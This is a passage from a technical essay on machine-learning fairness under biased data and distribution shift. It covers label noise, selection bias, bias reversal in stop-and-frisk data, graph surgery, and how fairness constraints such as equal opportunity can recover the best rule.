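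The phrase "whatever the scan shows" matters because doctors probably miss faint disease more often than obvious disease. Suppose there were equal numbers of faint and clear cases, and doctors missed half of the faint ones and none of the clear ones. They would have missed a quarter overall, so the correction would divide every recorded risk by 0.75. A faint scan with a true risk of 60% would have a recorded risk of 30%, which the correction would raise only to 40%. A clear scan with a true risk of 96% would end up at 128%. An impossible probability shows that the assumption is false, but smaller errors wouldn't produce one. The clinic could avoid the problem by retesting enough people to estimate the error rate for each kind of scan, but that would involve much of the work of relabelling.

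Sometimes an analyst can work out the error rate from the archive. If certain scans prove that a person is ill, and the archive lists only 75% of the group 1 patients with such scans as ill, then doctors missed a quarter of them. This method works only if such scans exist and doctors missed blatant cases as often as subtle ones. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) considers a related problem, in which an analyst has confirmed positives and a set of people of unknown status. It needs a similar assumption, that the negatives' distribution isn't a mixture that includes the positives' distribution. Without it, nobody could tell a population with many ill people from one whose healthy people look ill.

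Jones and colleagues accept that assumptions about how the labels went wrong can make a repair possible, but think these assumptions may be too strong to justify in practice. They suggest relabelling the data under one consistent policy. This would also correct the test set, whereas a formula that adjusts the scores would leave it unchanged. If the test labels stay uncorrected, an audit can make a classifier look more or less fair than it is. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) constructs a small example in which training on noisy labels makes a classifier look fair when it isn't. The reverse happens in our example. A rule that flags everyone with the sign has a false alarm rate of 10% in both groups, but the rate appears to be 15% in group 1 when measured on the archive, because the "false alarms" include ill people whom the doctors missed.

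### Who gets into the data

Unequal access to a clinic alters the archive by altering who appears in it, even if every label is right. Pfohl and colleagues give a rule for when such selection is harmless. An ideal model fitted to the selected data is right for the whole population if its inputs d-separate the inclusion variable $I$ from the outcome $Y$. The reason is a short application of Bayes' rule. With $x$ standing for all the model's inputs, possibly including the group,

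$$\frac{P(y \mid x, I=1)}{P(y \mid x)} = \frac{P(I=1 \mid x, y)}{P(I=1 \mid x)}$$

The left side compares what the model learns with what it should learn. If selection into the data doesn't depend on the outcome once the inputs are known, the numerator and denominator on the right are equal, and the model is right. The selected data must still include some people with each kind of input.

A hospital can therefore scan older people more often without biasing the model, as long as age is an input. If age isn't an input and the scan doesn't reveal it, the path $I \leftarrow \text{age} \to Y$ stays open. If older people are also more often ill, the model will then overestimate the risk for the general population.

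Pfohl and colleagues work through the possible mechanisms. For a model that uses both the scan and the patient's group, their results are as follows:

| Getting into the data depends on | Scores right for the whole population? | Same score means same risk in every group? |
|---|---|---|
| The scan, the group or both | Yes | Yes |
| The outcome only | No | Yes |
| The outcome and the group, or the outcome and the scan | No | Not guaranteed |

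When inclusion in the data depends on the outcome, the odds of the outcome are multiplied by the ratio of the two inclusion rates, $P(I=1 \mid \text{ill})/P(I=1 \mid \text{healthy})$. Pfohl and colleagues simulated two groups in which 80% of people with the outcome got into the data, but only 40% of those without it. This doubles the odds, so a true risk of 50% becomes a score of 67% in both groups. In another version, 80% of people without the outcome got in, along with 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. A true risk of 50% then becomes a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. The calibration curves in their experiment agreed with the theory.

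If the inclusion rates depend only on illness and group, this is an unfair prevalence disparity, and the prior-odds correction removes it. But access to care may also make inclusion depend on how the disease looks, for example if people in one group can reach a clinic only when their disease is advanced. The archive then misrepresents both how common the disease is in that group and how it presents, and correcting the prevalence fixes only part of the error.

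### When biased selection reverses the bias

In many datasets, a person's decision determines whether a label exists. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them, and police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that under selective labels, a model trained on prejudiced decisions can reverse the prejudice. This contradicts the common refrain "bias in, bias out", which means that such a model will reproduce the prejudice.

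In their setup, police officers see features $X$ that enter the records, such as age and location, and other information $U$ that doesn't, such as how a person behaves. An officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband, given all of this, is above some threshold. A prejudiced officer uses a lower threshold for African Americans. The analyst trains a model on the people officers searched, using only the recorded features and race. The model's inputs don't d-separate $I$ from $Y$, because $U$ affects both the search and, in general, the chance of finding contraband.

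To see the effect, take African American pedestrians who look identical in the records. Officers can tell from their behaviour that a third have a 10% chance of carrying contraband, a third have a 30% chance and a third have a 50% chance. The true average is 30%. The table shows what an ideal model would learn about them from each of three labels, as the officers' threshold falls:

| Officers search anyone whose risk is at least | Contraband, among people searched | Whether officers searched | Contraband, counting everyone not searched as having none |
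|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| 0% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The second column shows what Rambachan and Roth call **bias reversal**. When officers use a lower threshold, they search more low-risk people, which lowers the average risk in the training data. If the threshold for white pedestrians stays at 40% and their true risks are the same, the model scores them at 50%. An automated rule based on these scores would search white pedestrians first.

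The proof in their paper follows the same reasoning. They split each person's risk into the average for people with the same recorded features and race, plus a deviation that only the officer can see. Officers search when the deviation is above a cut-off, and more prejudice lowers the cut-off. As the cut-off falls, the average of the deviations above it falls or stays the same, and so does the model's score.

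In the last two columns, the model inherits bias in the ordinary way. More prejudice leads to higher scores if the analyst trains the model to predict the officers' decisions, or fills in "no contraband" for everyone they didn't search. The records come from the same searches in all three cases, so the direction of the bias depends on the analyst's choice of label and sample. Rambachan and Roth explain the difference by where the prejudice enters. In the second column it affects only who is in the sample, while in the last two it makes the label differ from the truth.

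Filling in missing labels is common in medicine, and it can distort tests as well as training. Otabor and colleagues followed the convention of treating an unrecorded finding as absent. They measured the model's ranking accuracy, which is the chance that it scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. For fluid around the heart, which the new hospital's records often left ungraded, the ranking accuracy was 0.77 under this convention and 0.68 among only the patients with a recorded grade. They regard these figures as bounds, because easy "healthy" cases raise the first and the second covers only patients whom somebody had a reason to grade.

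A score can favour a group without being accurate about it. In the policing example, prejudice brings the score for African Americans closer to the truth, because officers who search everybody produce a representative sample. In hiring, greater prejudice makes the score more favourable but less accurate. A manager who is prejudiced against a group hires only its most promising members, and their later success makes the group look better than it is. If the three kinds of people in the example were applicants, and the percentages were their chances of doing well, the true average would be 30%. A manager with a threshold of 30% would produce a score of 40%, and a prejudiced manager with a threshold of 50% would produce a score of 50%.

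Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of over 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They used the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the hidden information, and simulated different levels of prejudice by discarding the results of some searches. As the simulated prejudice against African Americans grew, fewer African Americans fell in the top half of predicted risk when the model learned from contraband among people searched, but more did when it learned from either of the other two labels. Because the searches were real but the prejudice was simulated, the results show that the mechanism can operate in realistic data but don't measure how large the effect was in New York.

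The result holds only if officers know something relevant that the records omit and their prejudice works like a lower threshold. Other kinds of prejudice, such as inaccurate stereotypes, may have different effects. Under fairly mild conditions, the result still holds when officers make random errors in judgement. Withholding race from the model makes no difference if the other features reveal it perfectly, but otherwise it can increase or decrease the gap between the groups.

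Rambachan and Roth also assume that a search always gives a correct label, which rules out annotation disparities. If an officer searched more African Americans and also ignored contraband found on white people, both groups' scores would fall, and no one could tell from the search records alone which effect was larger.

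## Predictors designed to survive the shift

Correcting a model for a new prevalence or a known labelling error requires at least one number from the target population. Sometimes a developer has no data from that population, perhaps because the model will be used in hospitals that haven't signed up yet. A selection diagram still shows which mechanisms may differ there. The developer can then build a predictor that doesn't rely on those mechanisms, or work out how badly a given predictor could perform.

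### Graph surgery

The simplest way to avoid an unreliable mechanism is to choose inputs that d-separate the outcome from every selection node, but this can rule out every input. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' lung cancer example, hospitals differ only in how they prescribe aspirin to smokers. If the records omit smoking, the only stable choice of inputs excludes both aspirin and chest pain.

Their own solution, the **graph surgery estimator**, uses both. It gives the prediction that would be right if nothing about the patients influenced who takes aspirin:

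$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{pain}, do(\text{aspirin})) \propto P(\text{cancer})\,P(\text{pain} \mid \text{cancer}, \text{aspirin})$$

Neither factor on the right involves the prescribing policy, so the records of any hospital in the diagram lead to the same scores.

In this invented example, half of all patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of cancer patients and 20% of other patients have chest pain. With aspirin, the figures are 40% and 5%. The source hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, while the target hospital gives it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers.

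| Patient with chest pain | Ordinary training | Graph surgery | Correct in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes aspirin | 58% | 47% | 30% |
| Doesn't take aspirin | 18% | 31% | 41% |

A model trained in the ordinary way learns to treat aspirin as a sign of smoking, but that association is reversed in the target population. Graph surgery does better there by producing a stable predictor, which gives the same scores everywhere. Those scores are still wrong in the target population, because they are exactly right only for a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking.

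If an unfair pathway runs into one of the inputs, and every influence on that input is absent from the unbiased population, surgery gives that population's own scores. But surgery deletes all the arrows into a variable, so it can't remove an unfair influence and keep a fair one.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between populations. If such a variable is hidden, mark the recorded variables that it affects.
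2. Delete all arrows into the marked variables.
3. For each subset of the remaining variables, check whether the source data determine the prediction that uses them as evidence. An existing algorithm for causal effects, called ID, does this.
4. Fit each formula that passes and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. If none passes, report failure.

Ranking predictors by source error does no harm here, because all the predictors being ranked are already stable. Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that the procedure returns only stable predictors and finds a stable surgery estimator whenever one exists. They also proved that surgery yields a stable predictor whenever a stable set of inputs exists, and sometimes when none does.

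One of those cases has the arrows $V_1 \to V_2 \to Y$, a hidden cause of both $V_1$ and $Y$, and a selection node pointing to $V_1$. No set of inputs is stable, but this formula is:

$$\sum_{v_1} P(y \mid v_1, v_2)\,P(v_1)$$

It averages over $V_1$ as recorded in the source data, so it does not use a new patient's own value of $V_1$. For a continuous outcome, the corresponding prediction has the lowest worst-case squared error of any continuous function of the inputs, even though the method searches only among stable functions.

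#### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

Surgery can also be used with a selection node on the outcome, where no choice of inputs can be stable. The sign from the previous section appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If prevalence may change, surgery deletes the arrows into the disease and keeps only the link from disease to sign. It then scores people with the sign at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 89% and people without it at 18%, as if half of all patients were ill. The correct scores in the target were 73% and 6.9%. The likelihood ratio stays the same after the shift, but the user still has to supply the prevalence to get the correct scores.

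For the clinic with the missed diagnoses, the procedure fails, as it should. The selection node points to the recorded label, and the label doesn't affect anything on the scan. Once the procedure removes the arrows into the label, the scan and the label are no longer connected, so the scan can't be used to predict the label.

#### How surgery did in tests

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin example with continuous variables. Ordinary regression had lower error than the surgery estimator when the new hospital's policy was close to those in the training data, but regression's error grew rapidly as the policy moved further from them. They also tried a method that uses no diagram and looks for stable inputs by comparing ten hospitals. It kept all the inputs in 70% of 500 repetitions, so it was usually no more stable than regression.

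For their test on real data, they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. They trained on three seasons of a year and tested on the fourth, using a diagram they had guessed. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. In two others it did clearly worse than ordinary regression, with a mean squared error of 54.8 against 47.7 in the worst case. Nobody knows the true diagram, so it's hard to tell whether the method or the guess caused the poor results.

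### Keeping accuracy and fairness stable together

A stable predictor can still treat groups unequally. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a flu model that uses temperature, exposure to the virus and age group. Testing sites differ in how well they measure temperature and in the ages of their patients. Dropping temperature kept the model's accuracy stable in simulations but made the error rates of the two age groups more unequal.

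Adding a fairness constraint to the training fixes this only if the constraint still holds at the new site. Singh and colleagues therefore require two things of the inputs $F$. First, $F$ must d-separate the outcome $Y$ from the selection node $S$, so that the prediction carries over:

$$Y \perp S \mid F$$

The other condition depends on the fairness metric. For equalised odds it is

$$F \perp S \mid Y, A$$

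A group's false positive rate is the average of the model's decisions over its healthy members. If those people have the same mix of inputs in both populations, the rate is the same in both. The same holds for the false negative rate and the group's sick members. Demographic parity uses the average over everyone in a group, so its condition is $F \perp S \mid A$.

Their algorithm ranks every subset of inputs by its error on source data and picks the best one that meets both conditions. It then trains a model on those inputs with an ordinary fairness constraint. For demographic parity, or for equality of just one of the two error rates, they proved that an ideal version of this model has the lowest worst-case error over all targets that meet the conditions, compared with any other fair model. With unlabelled target data, one can also weight the training examples to match the target's mix of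 inputs.

They tested the method on about 24,000 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The task was to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, with similar error rates for men and women. They split the patients at random into a source and a target, then made the two differ. In the source, they discarded half of the women, which lowered their share from 40% to 25%. In the target, they deleted the result of a relevant blood test, blood urea nitrogen, for half of the patients.

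The diagram implies that models should leave out that blood test. Models without it ranked patients in the target significantly better than models with it. Adding the fairness constraint then reduced the largest violation of equalised odds by 47%, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking quality for rare outcomes, fell by 0.8%.

That is a good trade-off, but the test conditions favored the method because the researchers created exactly the shifts that their diagram described. They also filled in missing blood results with the average value, and they acknowledge that this crude method's effect is mixed up with the effect of the shift. Because the diagnoses came from one database, a diagnostic bias against women would have affected both the source and the target.

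Under many shifts, no set of inputs meets the conditions. This is always the case when a selection node points directly to the outcome, as in the clinic. It is usually the case when another direct cause of the outcome shifts, because that can change who is ill within each group. The algorithm then returns no model.

### Neither low error nor causes alone

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, constructed an example in which two rules of thumb for choosing inputs are both poor advice. The first is to minimise error across several source populations, in the hope that whatever works in all of them is reliable. The second is to use only the direct causes of the outcome.

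All the variables in it are 0 or 1:

- Ten causes $C_1, \dots, C_{10}$ determine the outcome $Y$, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A hidden disturbance reverses $Y$ 20% of the time.
- $W$ records whether the disturbance occurred. It is wrong 1% of the time in the first source, 2% in the second and 50% in the target.
- $Z$ copies $Y$ 90% of the time and copies $W$ otherwise. This mechanism is the same everywhere.

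The causes also vary in how often they equal 1. The paper reports the following error rates for three predictors:

| Predictor | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes, corrected using $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ alone | 3% | 5% | 4% |

(The equations give slightly different figures: 1%, 2% and 50% in the top row, and between 4% and 5% throughout the bottom one. The conclusion is the same.)

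The predictor that uses $W$ does best in both sources, because $W$ nearly always shows when the disturbance has reversed the outcome. In the target, $W$ is no better than a coin toss, so the predictor is no better either. Having a second source did not prevent this failure, because $W$ happened to be reliable there too.

A predictor that uses only the causes is stable but loses a lot of accuracy. No function of the ten causes can detect the disturbance, so the error can't fall below 20%. The rule of thumb would exclude $Z$ because it is an effect of the outcome, yet $Z$ is accurate in all three populations because its mechanism doesn't change.

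In the clinic, restricting a model to causes would be harmful. The model couldn't use a scan, because a scan shows effects of a disease. The direct causes of the *recorded label* are the true condition, which is hidden, and the patient's group, which led doctors to miss cases. A causes-only model of the label would therefore predict from group membership alone. Whether an input is safe depends on which mechanisms change, so the direction of a causal arrow isn't enough to determine it.

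### Searching for the worst possible target

The source data and the diagram don't determine the target error of the predictor that uses $W$, because $W$'s mechanism in the target could be almost anything. They may still limit how large the error can get. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this **partial transportability** and compute the limit by solving an optimisation problem.

They consider collections of causal models, with one model for each source and one for the target. The source models must reproduce the source data, and any two populations must share each variable's mechanism unless the diagram allows it to differ. Among all the collections that meet these requirements, they look for the one in which the predictor has the highest target error.

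When variables take finitely many values, one can depend on another in only finitely many ways. If a binary $X$ is the only recorded cause of a binary $Y$, each individual must follow one of four functions: $Y$ is always 0, always 1, equal to $X$, or the opposite of $X$. Hidden variables can take any form, but they affect only how common each function is and how it relates to the value of $X$. The search can therefore run over a finite list of probabilities instead of all possible causal models. Jalaldoust and colleagues proved that both searches give the same maximum, so it is the tightest possible bound.

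For larger problems, a neural network can represent each mechanism, with the same network used wherever two populations share that mechanism. Parts of the target distribution that a source population already determines can be fitted in advance and held fixed, which reduces the search.

#### Causal Robust Optimization

The same search can train a predictor. **Causal Robust Optimization** starts with an arbitrary predictor and repeats three steps:

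1. Find the compatible target in which the current predictor does worst.
2. Generate data from that target and add them to a growing collection of datasets.
3. Retrain the predictor to make its highest error across the collection as low as possible.

The procedure stops when the search no longer finds a target much worse than those already in the collection. With unlimited data and an exact search, the resulting predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error, given the sources and the diagram.

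For example, in a test with coloured handwritten digits, the predictor had to decide whether a digit was at least five. Red agreed with a positive label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed this link to change. In the first target that the search generated, green was almost perfectly linked to the positive label, and the retrained predictor relied on colour. The next target reversed the link. Once the collection included both datasets, colour was useless, so the predictor learned to read the digit.

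Causal Robust Optimization had a worst-case error of about 25%, the same as a model trained on grey images. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training and 65% for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for relations that hold across the sources without using a diagram. The comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because only Causal Robust Optimization was given the information that colour might be unreliable.

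In the example with the ten causes, the procedure found the predictor that repeats $Z$ and estimated its worst-case error at 5%, compared with 90% for the predictor that uses $W$. The equations allow higher error for both predictors. If $W$ were always wrong, the predictor that uses it would be too. If, in addition, the number of causes equal to 1 were always even, $W$ would always be the opposite of $Y$, and $Z$ would be wrong 10% of the time. The theorem applies to the true maximum error, but a numerical search can stop short of it, so a reported bound may be too low.

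### Certifying fairness from a biased sample

A developer may care less about a model's exact error than about whether it treats groups alike in the whole population, but have data only from a biased selection of people. Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, borrow from database research the idea that a query on an incomplete table has a range of possible answers, because the table could be completed in many ways. Here the query is the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer. The possible completions are all the larger datasets that contain the biased one and agree with what the analyst knows about how people got into it.

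Suppose inclusion in a clinic's archive depends only on a person's group and on whether they live in the city or the countryside. A model refers people for further tests at these rates:

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Group 1 | 30% | 50% |

In the archive, three quarters of group 0 and a quarter of group 1 live in the countryside. The model refers 35% of each group, so it appears to satisfy demographic parity.

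The four rates carry over to the whole population, because nothing else affects who is in the archive. The mix of city and countryside does not. Without any information about that mix, group 1's overall rate could be as high as 50% and group 0's as low as 20%, so the gap could be up to 30 percentage points. In general, if $U$ stands for the variables that affect inclusion and $h$ for the model's answer, the gap in group 1's favour is at most

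$$\max_u P(h=1 \mid A=1, u) - \min_u P(h=1 \mid A=0, u)$$

A census would replace the bound with an exact answer. If three quarters of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 live in the countryside, the rates are 45% and 25%, and the gap is 20 points. If several variables affect inclusion and the census covers only some of them, the result is a narrower bound instead of an exact answer. The analyst needs only a list of the variables that directly affect inclusion, not the whole causal diagram.

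To train a fair model, Zhu and colleagues add the bound to the training loss as a penalty. This penalty is demanding because, without a census, the bound above reaches zero only if the model refers people at the same rate in both groups and both places. A model that referred nobody would meet this condition, so the certificate doesn't measure accuracy.

They tested the method on data about incomes, law school exams and mortgage applications. They simulated biased selection in the training data and left the test data unchanged. With logistic regression and no outside data, the gap in true positive rates stayed below 0.05 on all three datasets. Most standard fairness methods left larger gaps, since in some tests the biased training data already looked fair. The F1 score, which combines missed positives and false alarms, fell by around 8% on the income data under the strictest setting and by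 less than 1% on the other datasets. With a support vector machine instead of logistic regression, the gap on the income data was larger but still under 0.12, compared with more than 0.17 for the competing methods.

Outside data reduced the loss in predictive performance from enforcing fairness. On the income data, a predictor required to satisfy demographic parity had an F1 score of 0.52 without outside data and 0.59 with partial information about the population.

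The method assumes that every record in the archive is correct, because each possible completion contains the archive unchanged. It can therefore account for people who never reached the clinic, but not for ill people whom the clinic recorded as healthy.

#### Bounds without a diagram

An alternative is to assume a limit on the size of the shift. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive bounds for any fixed model under this assumption. If a group's prevalence changes by at most $B$ but the disease looks the same as before, the share of the group that the model flags changes by at most $B$ times the difference between the model's true and false positive rates for that group.

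In an archive where 40% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, a model that flags everyone with the sign flags 38% of the first group and 17% of the second, a gap of 21 points. If each prevalence may move by up to 10 points, the share flagged in each group may move by up to 7 points, so the gap could grow to 35. It could also shrink, because the bound ignores the direction of the change. An accurate model has a large difference between its true and false positive rates, so its demographic parity is more sensitive to this kind of shift.

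Chen and colleagues compared such bounds with real changes in US census data, using models that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. For models trained on 2014 data and used on 2018 data, the bound on the demographic parity gap correctly exceeded the actual change and was of the same order of magnitude. For models moved from one state to another, the bound was useful only for some decision thresholds. The data fitted the assumed kinds of shift only approximately. A user must also choose the limit $B$ in advance, which may be as hard to justify as a diagram.

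### What a wrong diagram costs

The most dangerous mistake is to treat a mechanism as fixed when it can change, because the methods still return an answer. Suppose the new hospital in the aspirin example prescribes without regard to smoking, which would otherwise make surgery exactly right, but 30% of its patients have lung cancer instead of 10%. If the diagram has no selection node for this difference, surgery still gives a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin a score of 47%, when the correct score is 77%.

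A bound fails in the same way. If the diagram for the ten-cause example had no selection node on $W$, and $W$ had been wrong 1% of the time in both sources, the predictor that uses $W$ would have a certified worst-case error of 1% but an actual error of 50% in the target. In the published example, $W$ is wrong 1% of the time in one source and 2% in the other, so enough data from both would reveal the missing node, but no amount of data from a single source would.

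The range that Zhu and colleagues compute also depends on the list of variables that affect inclusion. Suppose people in the countryside also come to the clinic only if they feel well enough to travel, and the model would refer 70% of all group 1 members there, rather than the 50% seen in the archive. The gap could then be 50 points, well above the certified 30.

Leaving a hidden cause out of the diagram can be as harmful as leaving out a selection node. Surgery uses the diagram to express a hypothetical intervention as a formula that can be computed from ordinary data. If the diagram omits an unrecorded illness that causes both lung cancer and chest pain, the aspirin formula no longer describes the intervention, and Singh's conditions may appear to hold when they don't.

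Excessive caution also weakens the guarantee, but the analyst can see the loss. If the diagram also allowed $Z$'s mechanism to change, $Z$ might be wrong every time, and the lowest error bound that could be guaranteed would rise from 10% to the 20% that the causes provide. With enough selection nodes, surgery fails, Singh's algorithm returns no model, and the bounds become too wide to be useful.

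For this reason, Singh and colleagues recommend a conservative diagram, which assumes an independence only when domain knowledge supports it well. The algorithm is then more likely to return nothing than to return an unfair model. They note that testing most of their conditions requires labelled data from the target. The exception is the fairness condition for demographic parity, which involves only the inputs and group membership, so unlabelled target records are enough to check it.

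## Whether fairness constraints can make up for biased data

A developer without a causal diagram or data from the target population can still add a fairness constraint to ordinary training. Training then picks the most accurate model among those that treat the groups alike in some measurable way. When the test data resemble the training data, the constraint can't improve on the ideal unconstrained model, because it only removes options. But when the training data are biased, it may remove models that rely on the bias. This works only if the best model for the unbiased population satisfies the constraint on the biased data and is at least as accurate on that data as any other model that satisfies it.

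### Recovering the best rule with equal opportunity

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed that **equal opportunity** can make up for biased data. This constraint is a weaker version of equalised odds that only requires every group to have the same true positive rate. They assume that each group has a best possible yes-or-no rule, which may differ between groups. They also assume that these rules flag the same fraction of each group, and that each person has the same chance $\eta$, below one half, of being an exception to their group's rule. The same share of each group is therefore actually positive.

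The data for group 0 are accurate. Group 1 makes up a fraction $r$ of the population, and its data go through three steps:

1. Each true positive stays in the data with probability $\beta_+$.
2. Each true negative stays with probability $\beta_-$.
3. Each remaining positive gets a negative label with probability $\nu$.

They illustrate the model with $\eta = 1/3$, $\beta_+ = 1/3$ and no other bias. In a clinic, this could mean that half of each group has some sign on the scan, and that two thirds of the people with the sign and one third of those without it are ill. Two thirds of the ill people in group 1 never reach the clinic.

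With 900 people in each group, group 1's archive contains 100 ill and 150 healthy people with the sign, and 50 ill and 300 healthy people without it. Healthy people outnumber ill people both with and without the sign, so a model trained in the ordinary way flags nobody in group 1.

| Rule | True positive rate in the archive, group 0 and group 1 | Errors in the archive (1,500 people) | Errors in the population (1,800 people) |
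|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone with the sign | 67%, 67% | 500 | 600 |
| Flag those with the sign in group 0 and nobody in group 1 | 67%, 0% | 450 | 750 |
| Flag nobody | 0%, 0% | 600 | 900 |
| Flag everybody | 100%, 100% | 900 | 900 |

Ordinary training picks the second rule, but equal opportunity forbids it. Under this constraint, a model can miss the ill people in group 1 only if it also misses those in group 0. That causes too many errors, so the most accurate rule still allowed is the correct one.

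Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule whenever two inequalities hold:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_-\big] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_- - \eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big] > 0$$

The first inequality comes from comparing the best rule with flagging nobody. The two differ only on the people the best rule flags. Among those people, recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives in group 0, but recorded negatives may outnumber recorded positives in group 1, which would make the square bracket negative. The inequality holds if group 0's surplus of recorded positives outweighs group 1's deficit. The second inequality comes from comparing the best rule with flagging everybody.

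The rest of the proof shows that no other rule needs checking:

- The best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Whether a positive goes missing or gets the wrong label doesn't depend on that person's features, so the share of recorded positives whom the rule flags stays the same.
- Suppose another rule flags some people in a group whom the best rule doesn't, and leaves out some whom it does. Shrinking both differences together can keep the true positive rate fixed without adding errors, until only one kind of difference is left.
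- Equal true positive rates then force the remaining difference to be the same size in both groups. The error on the biased data changes linearly with that size, so its minimum is at one end of the range, which means the best rule, flagging nobody or flagging everybody.

In the example, the inequalities hold as long as group 1 makes up less than three quarters of the population. If group 1 is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter, they hold however severe the bias is, provided some recorded positives remain in group 1.

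The theorem also applies to missed diagnoses. Suppose half of each group has the faint shadow, and 60% of people with it and 40% of people without it are ill. Doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases, so the recorded rates in that group are 45% and 30%, and ordinary training again flags nobody in group 1. Here $\eta = 0.4$ and $\nu = 1/4$, and equal opportunity restores the right answers if group 1 makes up less than two thirds of the population.

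#### Other constraints and reweighting

Equalised odds also works when ill people are missing from the data, under the same conditions, but it fails when they are included but labelled healthy. Some group 1 patients recorded as healthy are ill, and most of those have the shadow. Flagging the shadow therefore appears to have a false positive rate of 44% in group 1 and 40% in group 0, so the constraint excludes it.

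Demographic parity fails to make up for biased data when people are missing from the data. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, half of each group is positive and a perfect rule exists, but half of group 1's positives are missing. On the remaining data, the perfect rule labels half of group 0 positive but only a third of group 1, so it violates demographic parity.

Blum and Stangl are wrong to reject demographic parity for mislabelled data too, if mislabelling is the only bias. Changing labels doesn't change whom a rule flags. In the clinic, flagging the shadow still flags half of each group, and if the groups are the same size, it is the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity on the archive. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives conditions for demographic parity that lead to the same conclusion.

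A developer who knows that the groups have the same prevalence could instead reweight group 1's recorded positives until they are as common as group 0's. In the clinic, this raises the scores of 45% and 30% to 58% and 42%, which are close to the true 60% and 40% and on the same sides of one half. Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting works when the only bias is missing positives, and also when the only bias is mislabelled positives.

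Reweighting can fail when the two kinds of bias offset each other. Suppose a quarter of group 1 is positive and a perfect rule exists, but two thirds of the negatives are missing and half of the positives are mislabeled. A quarter of the remaining people still have a positive label, so reweighting changes nothing. Right and wrong labels are equally common among the true positives, so flagging them doesn't change the error in ordinary training. Equal opportunity breaks this tie, because a model that flagged none of them would also have to flag none of group 0's positives, which would raise its error.

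#### How much depends on the assumptions

Equal opportunity works here because the best rule has the same true positive rate in both groups, and the bias leaves that rate unchanged. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by citing alleged crimes that seem similarly common across groups although arrest rates differ greatly. In the first example, if a quarter of group 1 had the sign instead of half, the best rule would detect 40% of ill people in group 1 and 67% in group 0. Equal opportunity would then exclude that rule even if the data were perfect.

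Errors that depend on the scan cause the same problem. Suppose doctors missed half of the ill people in group 1 who lacked the shadow, but none of those who had it. Flagging the shadow would then appear to detect 75% of cases in group 1, when it actually detects 60%. The 75% would no longer match the rate in group 0, so the constraint would exclude the right rule.

Sharma and Deshpande relax another assumption by letting the chance of an exception vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds $\eta$ and the groups still have equal base rates. If $p$ is a group 1 member's true risk, the recorded risk under Blum and Stangl's bias is

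$$\tilde p = \frac{(1-\nu)\,p}{(1-c)\,p + c}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+}$$

This rises with $p$, so the bias doesn't change the order of people within the group. The most accurate model under equal opportunity uses a different cut-off for each group. In the clinic, the correct cut-off for group 1 is a recorded risk of 37.5%, but any cut-off between 30% and 45% gives the right answers, because no patient's recorded risk falls in that range.

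Real patients' risks have no such gap, so suppose instead that true risk varies continuously and has the same distribution in both groups. Equal true positive rates then require the same cut-off on true risk in each group. With groups of equal size, training puts that cut-off at a true risk of 57%, just as ordinary training does when the scans don't reveal the group. The constraint removes the difference between the groups, but patients with a risk between 50% and 57% still get the wrong answer.

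For arbitrary distributions, Sharma and Deshpande therefore prove a result about models that may abstain. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $\delta$, the ideal model abstains whenever the true risk is between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If this ideal model satisfies equal opportunity and the same two inequalities hold with $\delta$ in place of $\eta$, constrained training on the biased data produces a model that makes the same predictions as the ideal one for everyone outside that range. In the clinic, with $\delta = 0.4$ and equal groups, this guarantees the right answer for risks of at least 60% or at most 40%.

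They also prove a version for restricted families of models, such as linear ones. It requires that small distortions of the probabilities leave the best model unchanged, and that positives and negatives go missing at nearly the same rate.

### When a group is under-represented

Training data can also underrepresent a group without being distorted in any other way. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study this case for **risk parity**, which requires a model to have the same average loss in every group. They assume that a model's loss within each group is the same in both populations, so only the group sizes differ.

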